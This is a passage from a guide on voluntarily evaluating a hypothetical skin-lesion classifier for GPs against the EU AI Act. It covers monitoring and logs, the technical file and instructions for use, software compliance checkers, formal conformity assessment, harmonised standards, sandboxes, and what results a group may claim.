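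Monitoring the model's inputs and outputs gives an earlier warning of some problems, because it doesn't depend on biopsies. The model should flag about 21% of lesions in general practice, so a sudden change to 15% would stand out within a few hundred photographs. Noori and colleagues describe a case at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider that uses a model to predict hospital admissions. Its laboratories switched to a new kit for one blood test in March 2023, and the monitoring system had detected the shift in results by the middle of the year. In a simulation, leaving the shift uncorrected for 18 months changed the predicted risk by more than 0.1% for nearly a tenth of patients, which is a small effect. But this kind of monitoring can't replace the chart, because so few lesions are melanomas that a fall in sensitivity from 92% to 80% would change the share of lesions flagged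 by only about 0.1 percentage points.

An alarm also needs interpretation. In Bern, a CUSUM chart tracked the gap in AUC between men and women over successive 18-day periods. It briefly crossed its warning level in February 2026, and Noori and colleagues attribute the crossing to small patient groups in single periods. They had estimated the normal gap from only two periods, so the warning level was uncertain.

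### Whether a log can show that oversight was possible

A log could pass all three tests without showing whether anyone could have stopped a mistake. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a log may satisfy the letter of Article 12 but be no use as evidence for Article 14, on human oversight. The argument concerns yes-or-no findings about specific events, such as whether a person was able to intervene. To support such a finding, a record must classify the events in legally relevant terms and contain the relation on which the answer depends, such as who had authority at that moment. A log that gives only the action, the time and whether the system permitted it contains neither, and proof that nobody has tampered with the log doesn't supply the missing information.

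With the skin-lesion model, for example, a log with the entries "benign" and "no referral" would look the same whether a GP had examined the patient or a receptionist had just followed the screen, a misuse the hospital foresaw. The hospital should therefore also log the user's role, a reference to their training and authority on that day, and the time the decision took effect. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, an article from a privacy professionals' association, similarly lists a named reviewer, their decision authority, an intervention trigger and an escalation route as evidence of oversight.

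The argument's central claim is nearly true by definition, because investigators can't answer a question from a log alone if the log omits information the answer depends on. The claim's importance depends on how much of that information real logs leave out. Janssen accepts that the criterion would be trivial if logs in use already held the necessary information, and plans an experiment in which three panels of experts try to answer the same questions from a bare log, a log with relations, and a log with both relations and legal categories. The experiment has no results yet. Investigators may also be able to fill gaps in a log with staff rotas, training records and interviews.

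Janssen presents the extra log fields as necessary but not sufficient for a finding, since a clear record can still be false. For example, a GP could confirm having reviewed a result without looking at it. The log can show that the GP had 93 seconds and the authority to refer, but whether GPs use such opportunities well has to be tested in the reader study.

### Privacy and storage

Every field that makes the log more useful also reveals more about patients and GPs. The hospital can replace names with codes, keep the key to the codes in a separate system, encrypt the log and record who opens it. It can also store a reference to each photograph instead of a second copy, but must then keep the original for as long as replay is needed. Under Article 26, deployers that are required by data protection law to carry out an impact assessment must use the provider's instructions to prepare it. Those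 that are employers must also inform staff and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

GPs may object that the log monitors them as well as the model. Noori and colleagues recommend giving clinicians a strong voice in how a hospital governs its log. They also warn that staff who are judged by logged measures may improve the measures without improving care. For example, a GP who knows that managers count overrides might start agreeing with the model in doubtful cases.

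Storage costs vary widely. Photographs of 10,000 lesions a year, at 4 megabytes each, would take up about 40 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. Noori and colleagues estimate that MedLog could generate gigabytes to terabytes a day for a whole hospital, because some models run constantly. The Bern model, for example, produces a prediction for each patient every five minutes, or 288 a day.

They suggest saving space and limiting exposure by keeping detailed records only for a random sample or for cases that show some sign of risk, though they acknowledge that the second option biases the data towards cases already recognised as unusual. Selecting by risk score would be a serious mistake for the skin-lesion model, because missed melanomas have low scores and the hospital would discard the entries it needs to measure sensitivity. The hospital should keep every entry for the full three years,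 then replace them with monthly counts. If it has to erase a photograph earlier after a patient's successful request, it should log the deletion so that the next replay test doesn't count the missing file as a fault.

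## The technical file and the instructions for use: two documents for two readers

The hospital with the hypothetical skin-lesion model now has a data audit, test results, a reader study and a log. The AI Act would require it to present this evidence in two documents. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the technical file is for authorities and notified bodies. The instructions for use are for deployers, here the GP practices. In a voluntary evaluation, no authority will read the technical file, but the file still needs an outside reader who can check the work, such as an independent statistician or a future commercial partner.

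### The technical file, heading by heading

Under Article 11(2), the technical file for a medical device covers both the Act and device law. Aboy, Minssen and Vayena (2024), in *Navigating the EU AI Act*, expect manufacturers to add the information the Act requires to the file they already keep under device law. They consider the Act's list of required information substantially longer than what US regulators ask for, especially for moderate-risk devices.

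That list has nine headings, according to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page. The hospital can fill eight of them from its evaluation.

| Heading | What the hospital enters |
|---|---|
| 1. General description | Intended purpose, model version, supported phones, a picture of the GP's screen, a copy of the instructions for use |
| 2. Elements and development | Design log, datasheet for the photographs, labelling protocol, choice of cut-off, oversight measures, security measures, signed test reports |
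| 3. Monitoring, functioning and control | Sensitivity and specificity, results for each skin type, effect of blurred photographs, influence of wrong outputs on GPs |
| 4. Suitability of the metrics | Why the hospital reports sensitivity and specificity instead of overall accuracy |
| 5. Risk management | Hazard table, acceptance limits, who chose them and who disagreed |
| 6. Changes over the system's life | Version history, with the tests repeated after each change |
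| 7. Harmonised standards | Standards applied or, where there are none, the methods used instead |
| 8. EU declaration of conformity | "None: voluntary evaluation, no conformity claimed" |
| 9. Monitoring after release | Log design, control chart and its alarm level, follow-up of a sample of cleared lesions |

Heading 2 takes the most work because it covers the whole development process. It includes trade-offs, so the hospital has to explain why it accepted 360 false alarms to miss only 16 of 200 melanomas. It also requires test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. The hospital should also date and sign its acceptance limits before testing. Annex IV doesn't explicitly require this, but without a date the reader can't tell whether the limits were set before the tests.

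The wording under heading 8 matters because a declaration of conformity is a legal statement that the hospital isn't making. If the hospital left the heading blank, a reader could mistake the file for an unfinished legal one.

Annex IV requires descriptions but has no heading for verdicts. The hospital can add an index at the front that lists every sub-requirement with its verdict and the page where the evidence appears. It should keep all results in one table and refer to it throughout, because accuracy figures belong under headings 1, 2 and 3, and anyone who copies them by hand will eventually update one and forget the others.

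### What a GP practice needs to know

The instructions for use contain some of the same information as the technical file. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists the intended purpose, the expected accuracy, known risks, performance for particular groups and the oversight measures. It also lists practical information such as the provider's contact details, the hardware needed, the system's expected lifetime, how often it needs maintenance, and how to collect and read its logs.

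A practice also needs the results in a form it can use to plan referrals. A reviewer can work with a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 80%, but the practice needs to know that, at a prevalence of 1%, the model will flag about 2,070 of every 10,000 lesions and miss eight of the 100 melanomas. The practice must also know whom to call if the model stops flagging any lesions, and whether it can buy new phones without retesting the model.

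*Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, an interview study from October 2026, lists questions that potential users would ask suppliers, including what a tool adds compared with the existing gold standard. Neither Article 13(3) nor Annex IV explicitly requires a comparison with care without the system. The hospital should add one to both documents once it has measured how often GPs refer melanomas with and without the model.

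The table shows how the same results could appear in the two documents.

| Subject | Technical file | Instructions for use |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Supports GPs in deciding whether to refer a patient. Not for diagnosis by dermatologists, self-examination or decisions by reception staff. | Only a GP who has examined the patient should use the result. |
| Finding melanomas | 184 of 200 flagged (92%; 95% interval 87.4% to 95.0%). Limit: lower end at least 85%. Verdict: met. | The model missed 16 of 200 melanomas in our test. A "benign" result does not rule out melanoma. |
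| Dark skin | 15 of 20 flagged (75%; 53% to 89%). Same limit. Verdict: not shown. With 20 melanomas, no result could have met the limit. Gap to lighter skin: 19 points (4 to 41). Next step: cases from other hospitals. | We have not shown that the model works well enough on dark skin. It missed 5 of 20 melanomas, compared with 11 of 180 in lighter skin. Do not rely on a "benign" result for these patients. |
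| Blurred photographs | Sensitivity fell by 8 points (3.8 to 12.2). Limit: upper end at most 5. Verdict: not shown. | Retake a blurred photograph. If the second is also blurred, decide without the model. |
| Influence on GPs | When the model was wrong, GPs referred 50% of melanomas instead of 70% (fall of 20 points; 6 to 34). Limit: upper end at most 10. Verdict: not shown. | GPs in our study referred fewer melanomas after seeing a wrong "benign". Decide whether you would refer before you open the result. |

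### Why unfavourable results belong in both documents

The reviewer and the GP can do different things with the result for dark skin. The reviewer can confirm that the sample was too small and question whether the hospital should release the model at all. The GP can refer a patient despite a "benign" result, but only if the instructions give a reason to. The technical file includes the instructions, so the reviewer can spot a result that the hospital left out of them. The practice never sees the file, so it cannot tell what the instructions leave out.

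The Act's wording gives providers some room to omit such results. Article 13 requires the instructions to be complete and correct, but requires performance in specific groups only "when appropriate". Annex IV requires accuracy in specific groups without that qualification. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), a workshop report, points out that Article 13's conditional phrasing allows broad interpretation. A voluntary evaluator can treat every item marked "when appropriate" as required.

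GPs should see the figure for dark skin, even though it is based on only 20 melanomas and might be due to chance. They could read too much into it, but without it they will probably assume that the 92% applies to all their patients, and the evidence for that is even weaker. Giving the counts (5 of 20) instead of a percentage lets them see how little data there is. The hospital should also avoid writing that it "found no evidence of poor performance" in dark skin, because many readers would find that reassuring, while the measured gap suggests that performance is worse.

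### Whether readers can find the warning

Instructions must be concise as well as complete, so the order of their contents matters. In *Transparency in healthcare AI*, Spagnolli, Tolomini and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could guess where to find information in them. They condensed the list in Article 13 into 12 section titles and recruited 812 managers, health professionals, patients and IT workers. Each participant saw two of 24 possible user questions and picked the section they thought most likely to hold the answer.

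For questions about human oversight and protection against intruders, 71% chose the same section. Fewer than half agreed on 14 of the 24 questions, including where to find out which patients the device is not recommended for (44%). The hospital should therefore put its warning about dark skin on the first page and repeat it under limitations and under performance in specific groups.

The groups also had different priorities. Health professionals ranked the question of which patients are under-represented second of the 24, while managers ranked it tenth. These ranks are rough because only about ten health professionals rated each question. Still, managers who buy a system may not look for the information that clinicians need most, and a supplier who writes for the buyer could easily make it hard to find.

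Spagnolli and colleagues tested section titles, not finished instructions, so their study doesn't show whether people would understand the text. The hospital can test this by giving GPs the instructions and asking what they would do after a "benign" result for a patient with dark skin. If it sets the same 85% limit as for sensitivity, it needs at least 22 GPs, even if they all answer correctly. Plain wording should help. In the study, 203 participants marked "resilience" as obscure, more than for any other word.

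### Model cards, datasheets and formats inspired by the Act

A team can start from one of the many documentation formats that researchers have published. *AID-RT*, a 2026 model card for radiotherapy, summarises the best-known general ones, including model cards from Google researchers and datasheets from Microsoft. Three newer formats, Use Case Cards, AI Cards and the TechOps templates, are based on the AI Act.

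| Format | What it documents | What the Act's lists require in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | The model, its training and test data, its performance | Risk management, oversight measures, logs, monitoring plan |
| Datasheet | Why and how someone collected a dataset, and what it contains | Everything about the model and its users |
| Use Case Card | Intended purpose, users and situation of use | Data and test results |
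| AI Card | A summary of the system, its context and its risks, for people and software | The full evidence behind the summary |
| TechOps templates | Data, model and application over the whole life cycle | Clinical content, which the team has to supply |

The formats fit different parts of the task. A datasheet goes almost unchanged into heading 2 of the technical file, where Annex IV mentions datasheets by name. A model card is closer to the instructions for use, because it is short and covers performance. A Use Case Card can help with heading 1. The TechOps templates are the best starting point for a whole file. Formats for healthcare also exist. For example, *Enhancing Transparency and Traceability in Healthcare AI* (Sinaci, Postaci and Cavdaroglu, 2025) proposes an AI Product Passport for recording where a system comes from.

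Buscemi and colleagues have assessors judge transparency by checking that someone maintains a model card, that datasheets are accessible and that the documents disclose limitations. The hospital could pass all three checks with an outdated card that reports the sensitivity of version 1.2 while GPs use version 1.3. *VERA* attributes this problem to timing, since people usually write model cards and datasheets by hand after a test, and nothing ties the document to a particular run when they repeat or update the test.

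### What makers have disclosed to the public

Before the Act existed, *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) examined how much the makers of medical AI told the public. It covered all 14 radiology products in MDR class IIb listed in an independent register in January 2023. For each product, the researchers searched the vendor's website, the register, open-access papers with company authors, and Eudamed, the EU's database of medical devices. One researcher then answered 55 questions per product, giving one point for full information, half a point for partial information and none for missing information.

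The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%, or 16 points out of 55. Most products came with a full description of their intended use, and ten had published performance results. But seven products had no public information on training data, only five had even partial results for different demographic groups, and none had information on how the vendor monitored bias. Products with scientific papers scored at least 22.7%, while the four without papers scored at most 11.8%.

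These scores measure how much information vendors published, not quality. Vendors may have given regulators and customers much more. Fehr and colleagues wrote the questionnaire themselves and did not check whether the published information was correct. They spent at most ten minutes on each website, though few hospital buyers would search for longer.

Later surveys point to similar gaps, but most cover the United States, where the regulator publishes a summary for each device. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) looked at 691 devices cleared up to 2023 and found demographic characteristics for 4.5% and an assessment of bias for 8.7%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 15.5% of summaries for the 168 devices authorised in 2024 gave race or ethnicity, and fewer than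 a fifth gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity.

The largest survey, *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026), checked summaries from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on six principles, including fairness, robustness and traceability. Of 519 summaries, 24.7% had evidence on none of the six and no summary had evidence on all. These figures are too favourable because the researchers had excluded 586 other summaries for lack of relevant evidence. With those included, about 65% of the 1,105 summaries had none. Overall reporting did not improve significantly over the five years. The share with evidence on fairness rose from 12.8% to 33.5%, but the share with evidence on usability fell from 36.2% to 16.2%.

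*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (2026), a Japanese review, comes closest to the subject of Article 13 because it examined package inserts, the information that accompanies a product. It found no results broken down by demographic group or scanner manufacturer. In Europe, *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* reported in May 2026 that detailed information on what CE-marked products do was still not public and that Eudamed was not yet filled.

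The technical file under Article 11 is for authorities and the instructions for use under Article 13 are for deployers, so neither article gives patients or researchers a right to see the documents. A voluntary evaluator can still publish the instructions and the index of verdicts, since neither needs to contain patient data or source code.

### Evidence that software records and checks

Software can reduce the risk that a document drifts away from the test it describes. In April 2026, Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, presented a tool that collects evidence while a team trains or runs a model. It stores the evidence in OSCAL, a format that the US standards institute NIST developed for cybersecurity, to which they added 16 properties for AI. Seven automatic probes capture:

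- which library functions the code calls
- digital fingerprints of the data and the model
- all software components and their versions
- the operating system and processor environment
- the hardware resources used
- estimated carbon emissions
- whether the tool carried out the checks

A person writes each rule, and the software then checks it in four steps:

1. It reads the rule, which names a measure, a comparison and a limit. The rule can also hold the reason for the limit and the number of the hazard it addresses.
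2. It calculates the measure from the data or the model's predictions.
3. It compares the result with the limit and records "satisfied" or "not satisfied".
4. If the rule fails, it creates an entry in a risk list and an open item in a repair plan. Depending on the setting, it also logs the failure silently, sends a warning or stops the run.

The medical trial of the tool used a published model that outlines 105 anatomical structures on CT scans. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues downloaded the finished model, as a hospital might, and wrote rules for sensitivity, specificity and the Dice coefficient, which measures how much the model's outline overlaps the correct one. The tool applied the rules to patients grouped by age and sex and produced 37 rows of results. It also recorded the versions of the main programs and 47 other components. The paper gives no values or limits for the 37 rows, so the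 trial shows that the tool can record an evaluation of a medical model but not how well the model performed.

Their other trial, on credit scoring, shows the risk of trusting a recorded pass. The recorded ratio of positive outcomes between men and women was 0.818, which met the minimum of 0.80, but the breakdown by sex in the same trial gives 0.787, which would fail. A reader needs to know which data went into each figure. The lead author also founded the company that develops the tool, so an independent trial would be useful.

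The paper wrongly places the CT system under Annex III of the Act. Medical devices become high-risk through Article 6(1) and Annex I. A team that copied the paper's classification would put the wrong legal basis in every record and prepare for a deadline of December 2027 instead of August 2028.

The hospital would have to adapt the rules, because the tool has only two outcomes and a voluntary evaluation needs to distinguish "not met" from "not shown". It can record "met" if the lower end of the interval for sensitivity is at least 85%, "not met" if the upper end is below 85%, and "not shown" otherwise. For dark skin, the interval runs from 53% to 89%, so the verdict is "not shown". A single pass/fail rule based on the lower end would have recorded the same result as a failure.

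Such a tool leaves much of the technical file to people, who still have to write down why they chose the cut-off, how they ran the reader study and who objected to a limit. The tool also can't establish that the labels are right, because a digital fingerprint proves only that nobody has changed the label file since the test.

### How well software judges a file

Some developers let software assess the documentation to save money, since some estimates suggest that an assessment under the Act takes up to two and a half days and costs up to €7,500 per system. Four recent projects show what such software can do, but each measured something different.

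*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026; first appeared October 2025) tested language models as assessors of compliance with the Act. A model wrote 120 excerpts from technical files for invented systems, some with deliberate violations. Three legal experts rated each excerpt from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to comply with one article of the Act, and ten language models did the same. Agreement with the experts' median rating, measured by a weighted kappa, ranged from 0.624 for o3 mini to 0.863 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best model came within one point of the experts on 113 of the 120 excerpts.

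The experts agreed less well with each other, at 0.651 on a related measure. In the worst case, two gave an excerpt the top score and the third gave it the lowest. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a median smooths out differences between individual raters, but they show that the models were being compared with a rather uncertain standard. Some models also erred mostly in one direction. The weakest gave higher scores than the experts on 54.2% of excerpts and lower scores on only 1.7%. Scoring too high is the more dangerous error for anyone checking a medical device. The ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. The excerpts covered Articles 9, 10, 12, 14 and 15 but no medical devices.

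The publicly available online compliance checkers did much worse. In September 2026, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues examined 12 of them, including one from a public authority, in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*. They entered six invented systems, none of them medical, into the eight questionnaire-based checkers and analysed the 48 resulting reports. The checkers covered risk classification fairly consistently but were weaker on data governance, robustness and cybersecurity. Their advice often repeated the legal duty without naming a next step. Tao and colleagues conclude that the checkers are suitable only for early orientation and may create a false sense of compliance.

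*ComplianceAtlas* describes software with a narrower task, which is to classify the gaps in an organisation's answers to a compliance questionnaire, such as missing limits or missing monitoring. On 41 answers about nine systems, it reached an F1 score of 0.831 on this task, compared with 0.533 for the best alternative. Fixed rules handled the 68% of cases with clear evidence, and a language model handled the rest. The software made no errors when checking whether an organisation keeps its logs for the legal minimum of six months. That check would also pass the skin-lesion model if its logs were kept for only six months, although the hospital needs three years.

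Staff at the bank BNP Paribas use the VERA dashboard to read the results of tests on language models, not to judge files. They can open each score to see the tests and answers behind it. Before the dashboard, a colleague had to go through a 209-line log to answer one reviewer's question about a single score. In a trial with ten participants, the average time per question fell from 56 to 30 seconds with the dashboard. All participants used the two methods in the same order, so practice may explain part of the gain. Most were researchers, not the compliance staff for whom the bank built the dashboard.

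| Project | What the software works on | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Marino and colleagues | 120 invented excerpts from technical files | Agreement with experts from 0.624 to 0.863 |
| Tao and colleagues | Questionnaire answers about six invented systems | Suitable only for early orientation |
| *ComplianceAtlas* | 41 questionnaire answers about nine systems | F1 score of 0.831 for naming gaps |
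| *VERA* | Test results of language models | Reading time down from 56 to 30 seconds |

The first two rows differ partly because the tasks differ. The language models assess a page of detailed documentation against one article, while most checkers apply fixed rules to a few short answers about the whole Act. A good score on one task is therefore poor evidence of ability on another, and nobody has yet shown that software can judge a complete technical file for a medical device. All four also depend on the information people give them. If the hospital wrote that it had tested 200 melanomas when it had tested 50, a language model reading the file could not detect the error.

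Software is more useful to the hospital for finding omissions than for giving verdicts. To measure how well the software finds them, the hospital makes 20 copies of its technical file and puts one fault in each, for example by deleting the result for dark skin, changing "not shown" to "met" or giving a different sensitivity in the instructions. The hospital then counts how many of the 20 faults the software reports and how many false alarms it raises on the original file. Two people who did not write the file should read some of the same copies, because the legal experts' disagreements suggest that a single human reader would miss things too.

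## How a voluntary evaluation differs from a formal conformity assessment

Outside readers' approval of the hospital's technical file has no legal effect, however thorough their review. Only a conformity assessment can show in law that a high-risk system fulfils the AI Act's requirements. The invented skin-lesion model would need one before GP practices could use it in routine care, because the MDR's exemption for in-house devices ends when a hospital transfers the device to another legal entity, and most GP practices are separate businesses. A voluntary evaluation can't replace the CE mark where the law requires one, but the hospital may test the model on stored photographs or in a properly authorised study without it.

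### The formal route, step by step

Under Article 43(3), the provider of a medical device follows the assessment procedure in the MDR or IVDR, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of that procedure. The table lists each step and what replaces it in a voluntary evaluation.

| Step | Formal route | Voluntary evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system (Article 17) | Written procedures for the provider's whole organisation | Written procedures for the evaluation itself |
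| Technical file (Article 11) | One file for device law and the Act | A file under the same headings |
| Outside assessment | A notified body examines the file and can demand more tests | A reviewer whom the team chooses and who has no legal powers |
| Decision | A certificate, or a refusal with reasons | A verdict on each sub-requirement |
| EU declaration of conformity (Article 47) | The provider signs it and takes legal responsibility | None |
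| CE mark (Article 48) | The provider adds it, with the notified body's number | None, and using the mark would be unlawful |
| Registration | In Eudamed, under device law | None, though the team can publish its plan and results |
| Surveillance | Audits, inspections by authorities and a duty to report serious incidents | Monitoring that the team sets up and can stop |
| Penalties (Article 99) | Fines for breaching the provider's duties | None for missing a self-chosen limit |

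The Act's database of high-risk systems covers those listed in Annex III, so most medical devices appear only in Eudamed. The fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized firms, whichever is lower). Each member state decides to what extent it fines public bodies, which could include university hospitals.

A quality management system is the largest item that a voluntary evaluation lacks, because Article 17, which requires one, is not among the seven articles that organise the evaluation. The system covers how the provider designs, tests and changes its products, manages data, handles incidents and assigns responsibility. Device manufacturers usually have one already under ISO 13485, the international standard for their industry, and the law firm Taylor Wessing advises them to add the AI Act's requirements to it rather than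 build a second system. A research group has little reason to write procedures for a whole company, but it should adopt the parts that protect its evidence, such as rules on who may change an acceptance limit, sign a test report or release a new model version.

### What a notified body can do that a reviewer cannot

The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the powers of a notified body. Where relevant, the body gets full access to the training, validation and test data, remotely if necessary. It can require the provider to supply further evidence or run further tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It can also obtain the model and its parameters, but only after a reasoned request and once all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

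In the voluntary evaluation, the hospital's result for dark skin is "not shown", and the hospital decides whether to look for more cases. A notified body could require more cases and refuse the certificate if the hospital didn't supply them. If the training data themselves failed the Act's requirements, the hospital would have to retrain the model before applying again.

Annex VII also makes it harder for providers to shop around for a lenient assessor. They may choose their notified body, but must declare in writing that they have not lodged the same application with another. A voluntary evaluation has no such rule, so a team could consult three statisticians and acknowledge only the one who approved. The hospital can guard against this by naming its reviewer in the plan before testing and publishing the review whatever its conclusion.

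A conformity assessment can be formal without an outside assessor. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) distinguishes third-party assessment from internal assessment, in which providers check their own systems. An in-house emergency triage tool that is high-risk only under Annex III would take the internal route. Its provider might run the same tests as a voluntary evaluator, but would also need a quality management system and would have to sign a declaration that authorities could hold it responsible for.

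### When a changed system needs a new assessment

A certificate covers a system as the notified body assessed it. The provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that affects compliance or changes the intended purpose.

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, illustrates how hard this can be to judge. In the paper's example, an emergency department uses a certified system that sorts patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients, so the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. The hospital's own engineers make further changes that the provider doesn't oversee. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists the system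 is the same, but many clinicians think it needs a full reassessment.

Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same only if it keeps the same function, the same requirements for working properly, and the same level of performance against them. The triage system would fail this test unless the provider had planned for the changes. The third condition needs some tolerance because measured performance varies by chance even when the model does not change. Ferrario offers the proposal as a conceptual aid for auditors and has not validated it as a compliance procedure.

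A voluntary evaluator can apply the same idea by listing in advance the changes that cancel a verdict. For the skin-lesion model, the list should include retraining, a new cut-off and a new group of users. A verdict of "met" for version 1.3 would carry over to version 1.4 only after the hospital repeated the affected tests.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Harmonised standards are meant to supply the technical detail that Articles 9 to 15 leave out. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, authorities presume that a system that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission explains that this presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who must then disprove conformity. They can still do so, for example with evidence that a device harms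 patients.

As of July 2026, only the standard on quality management was finished, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité. The standards for the seven articles were still drafts, marked by the prefix "pr".

| Subject | Article of the Act | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286:2026 (published) |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 |
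| Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | prEN 18284 |
| Bias | 10 | prEN 18283 |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 |

In October, EN 18286 was still the only one of these standards that had been published. Publication alone doesn't create the presumption of conformity, because the European Commission first reviews whether the text reflects the Act and then submits it for citation in the Official Journal. A provider who wants to rely on EN 18286 therefore has to look for its reference there, not just in a standards catalogue.

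An international standard doesn't have this effect either. Many organisations already follow ISO/IEC 42001, which covers managing AI within an organisation. But the Commission considers the standard's goals and definitions out of line with Article 17, so it requested a separate European standard. A supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may show that the company is well organised, but it doesn't show that a particular device meets the AI Act.

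A voluntary evaluator can draw ideas from the drafts, and should record the number and date of each version because the text may change.

### Why a strict limit has no legal standing

Raising the hospital's sensitivity limit from 85% to 95% would not give it any more legal effect, because the hospital would still have chosen the number itself. The presumption of conformity comes from meeting standards cited in the Official Journal or "common specifications", which the Commission can adopt when suitable standards are missing.

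This rule also makes practical sense because a strict limit can still omit what matters. A program that flagged every lesion would meet the 95% limit, since its confidence interval on 200 melanomas would start at 98%, but it would be useless to GPs. An authority could accept the hospital's sensitivity figure and still object that the test set included too few patients with dark skin, or that the hospital should have compared the model with GPs' unaided decisions.

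In a formal assessment without harmonised standards, providers also have to choose their own limits, but a notified body examines the choice and can reject it. A well-argued limit from a voluntary evaluation can therefore become useful evidence later, and the reasons for it will probably help more than its strictness.

### What a group may say about its results

A group may describe its tests, limits and verdicts. It should not claim that the model complies with the Act, or use words such as "certified" and "approved" that imply an official decision. The following wordings would suit the skin-lesion example.

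| Avoid | Write instead |
|---|---|
| "AI Act compliant" | "We used Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act to organise our evaluation. We did not seek a conformity assessment and claim no conformity." |
| "Meets the accuracy requirement of Article 15" | "The model flagged 184 of 200 melanomas (92%; 95% interval 87.4% to 95.0%). This met our own limit, which we set before testing." |
| "Works on all skin types" | "We have not shown that the model works well enough on dark skin, where it missed 5 of 20 melanomas." |
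| "Keeps the GP in control" | "When the model wrongly cleared a melanoma, GPs referred 50% of cases, compared with 70% without the model." |
| "Independently certified" | "A statistician outside the project repeated the analysis of sensitivity and specificity." |

The first statement should appear close to the results, because readers often copy a table without the text around it. Teams should also avoid reporting a total such as "17 of 20 requirements met". It looks like a score for partial compliance, but one unmet requirement prevents conformity, and the number of sub-requirements depends on how the team split the Act's text.

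Careless wording can break the law. Article 7 of the MDR prohibits labelling, instructions and advertising that may mislead users or patients about a device's intended purpose, safety or performance, including by failing to mention a likely risk. An advertisement that gave the 92% but left out the result for dark skin could breach this rule even though the figure was correct. For products sold to consumers, EU law on unfair commercial practices also bans false claims that a public or private body has approved them.

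Claims can change what the law requires, because under the MDR a device's intended purpose depends partly on what the manufacturer says in promotional material. If the hospital invited people on its website to check their own moles, it would extend the intended purpose to self-examination, for which it has no evidence. A group that presents its work as research should also describe it as research in its press releases and on its demonstration pages.

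When a supplier calls a product "AI Act ready" before the rules apply, the hospital buying it should ask who assessed it, against which text, and which version of the product was assessed. "Ready" has no legal meaning and could refer to anything from a notified body's preliminary review to an online questionnaire.

### Sandboxes and testing facilities

A developer who wants official feedback before a formal assessment can apply to an AI regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme for testing systems before they reach the market. Every member state must have at least one by August 2027. Participation is voluntary, and start-ups and other small companies can use the core services free of charge. The supervising authority explains the legal duties, comments on the system's design and risk management, and issues an exit report. Notified bodies must take that report into account, but it is not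 a certificate. Participants who follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith are also protected from fines under the Act, unlike a team working alone.

Some sandboxes give only legal guidance, while others include technical tests. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, October 2026) presents open-source software for the second kind. The user describes the system in a questionnaire, picks tests from a catalogue, and decides which results each participant may see. The software stores results from different tools in one format and produces separate report sections for engineers, lawyers and regulators. A hospital can install it on its own computers, so patient data can stay in the hospital.

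The catalogue has ten integrated tools so far. Some test language models for properties such as resistance to manipulation, and others test conventional machine learning for properties such as classification performance and data drift. The hospital could use the second group for its lesion classifier. It would have to organise its reader study separately, because none of the tools measures whether clinicians notice errors.

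The software was tried in a small, non-medical trial on an Italian start-up's chatbot, which helps organisations write data protection assessments in three languages. The testers ran one existing benchmark and one purpose-built test outside the software, then used the software to combine and report the results, which contributed to the official exit report. The trial shows that the combining and reporting parts can work in a real sandbox, but it did not cover the questionnaire or the component that runs the tests.

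Buscemi and colleagues also identify a conflict of interest that applies equally to voluntary evaluations. A provider who helps choose the tests can make a system look good by leaving out the unfavourable ones. Their software records the selection and prints it in the report, and the authority can demand a minimum set of tests. In a voluntary evaluation, the list of sub-requirements shows what was left out, because untested items remain visible as "not shown", but nobody can require the provider to run the missing tests.

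Testing and Experimentation Facilities are EU-funded networks that give developers access to specialist equipment, data and expertise without official supervision. One of them, TEF-Health, is for medical AI and robotics. A test there is more independent than one the hospital runs itself, and may solve practical problems such as finding photographs from other countries. The facility's report would be evidence for a conformity assessment but would not replace it.

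### Whether medical devices should answer to the AI Act directly

The formal route described above may not last. Lawmakers have argued since 2025 over whether the AI Act should apply to medical devices directly or only through requirements written into device law.

The trade association MedTech Europe wants a single route through the MDR and IVDR. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), it argues that device law already sets rigorous requirements and that a second layer adds paperwork and may delay patients' access to new technology without improving safety. It supported the European Parliament's earlier position. According to its *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, that position would keep the safeguards on oversight, data and logging but have the existing notified bodies check them under device law.

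Three legal scholars argued the opposite in March 2026 in Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk*, published by a group that campaigns on access to medicines. They make four points:

- Patients need the safeguards now, while requirements moved into device law would depend on later legislation with no guaranteed date or content.
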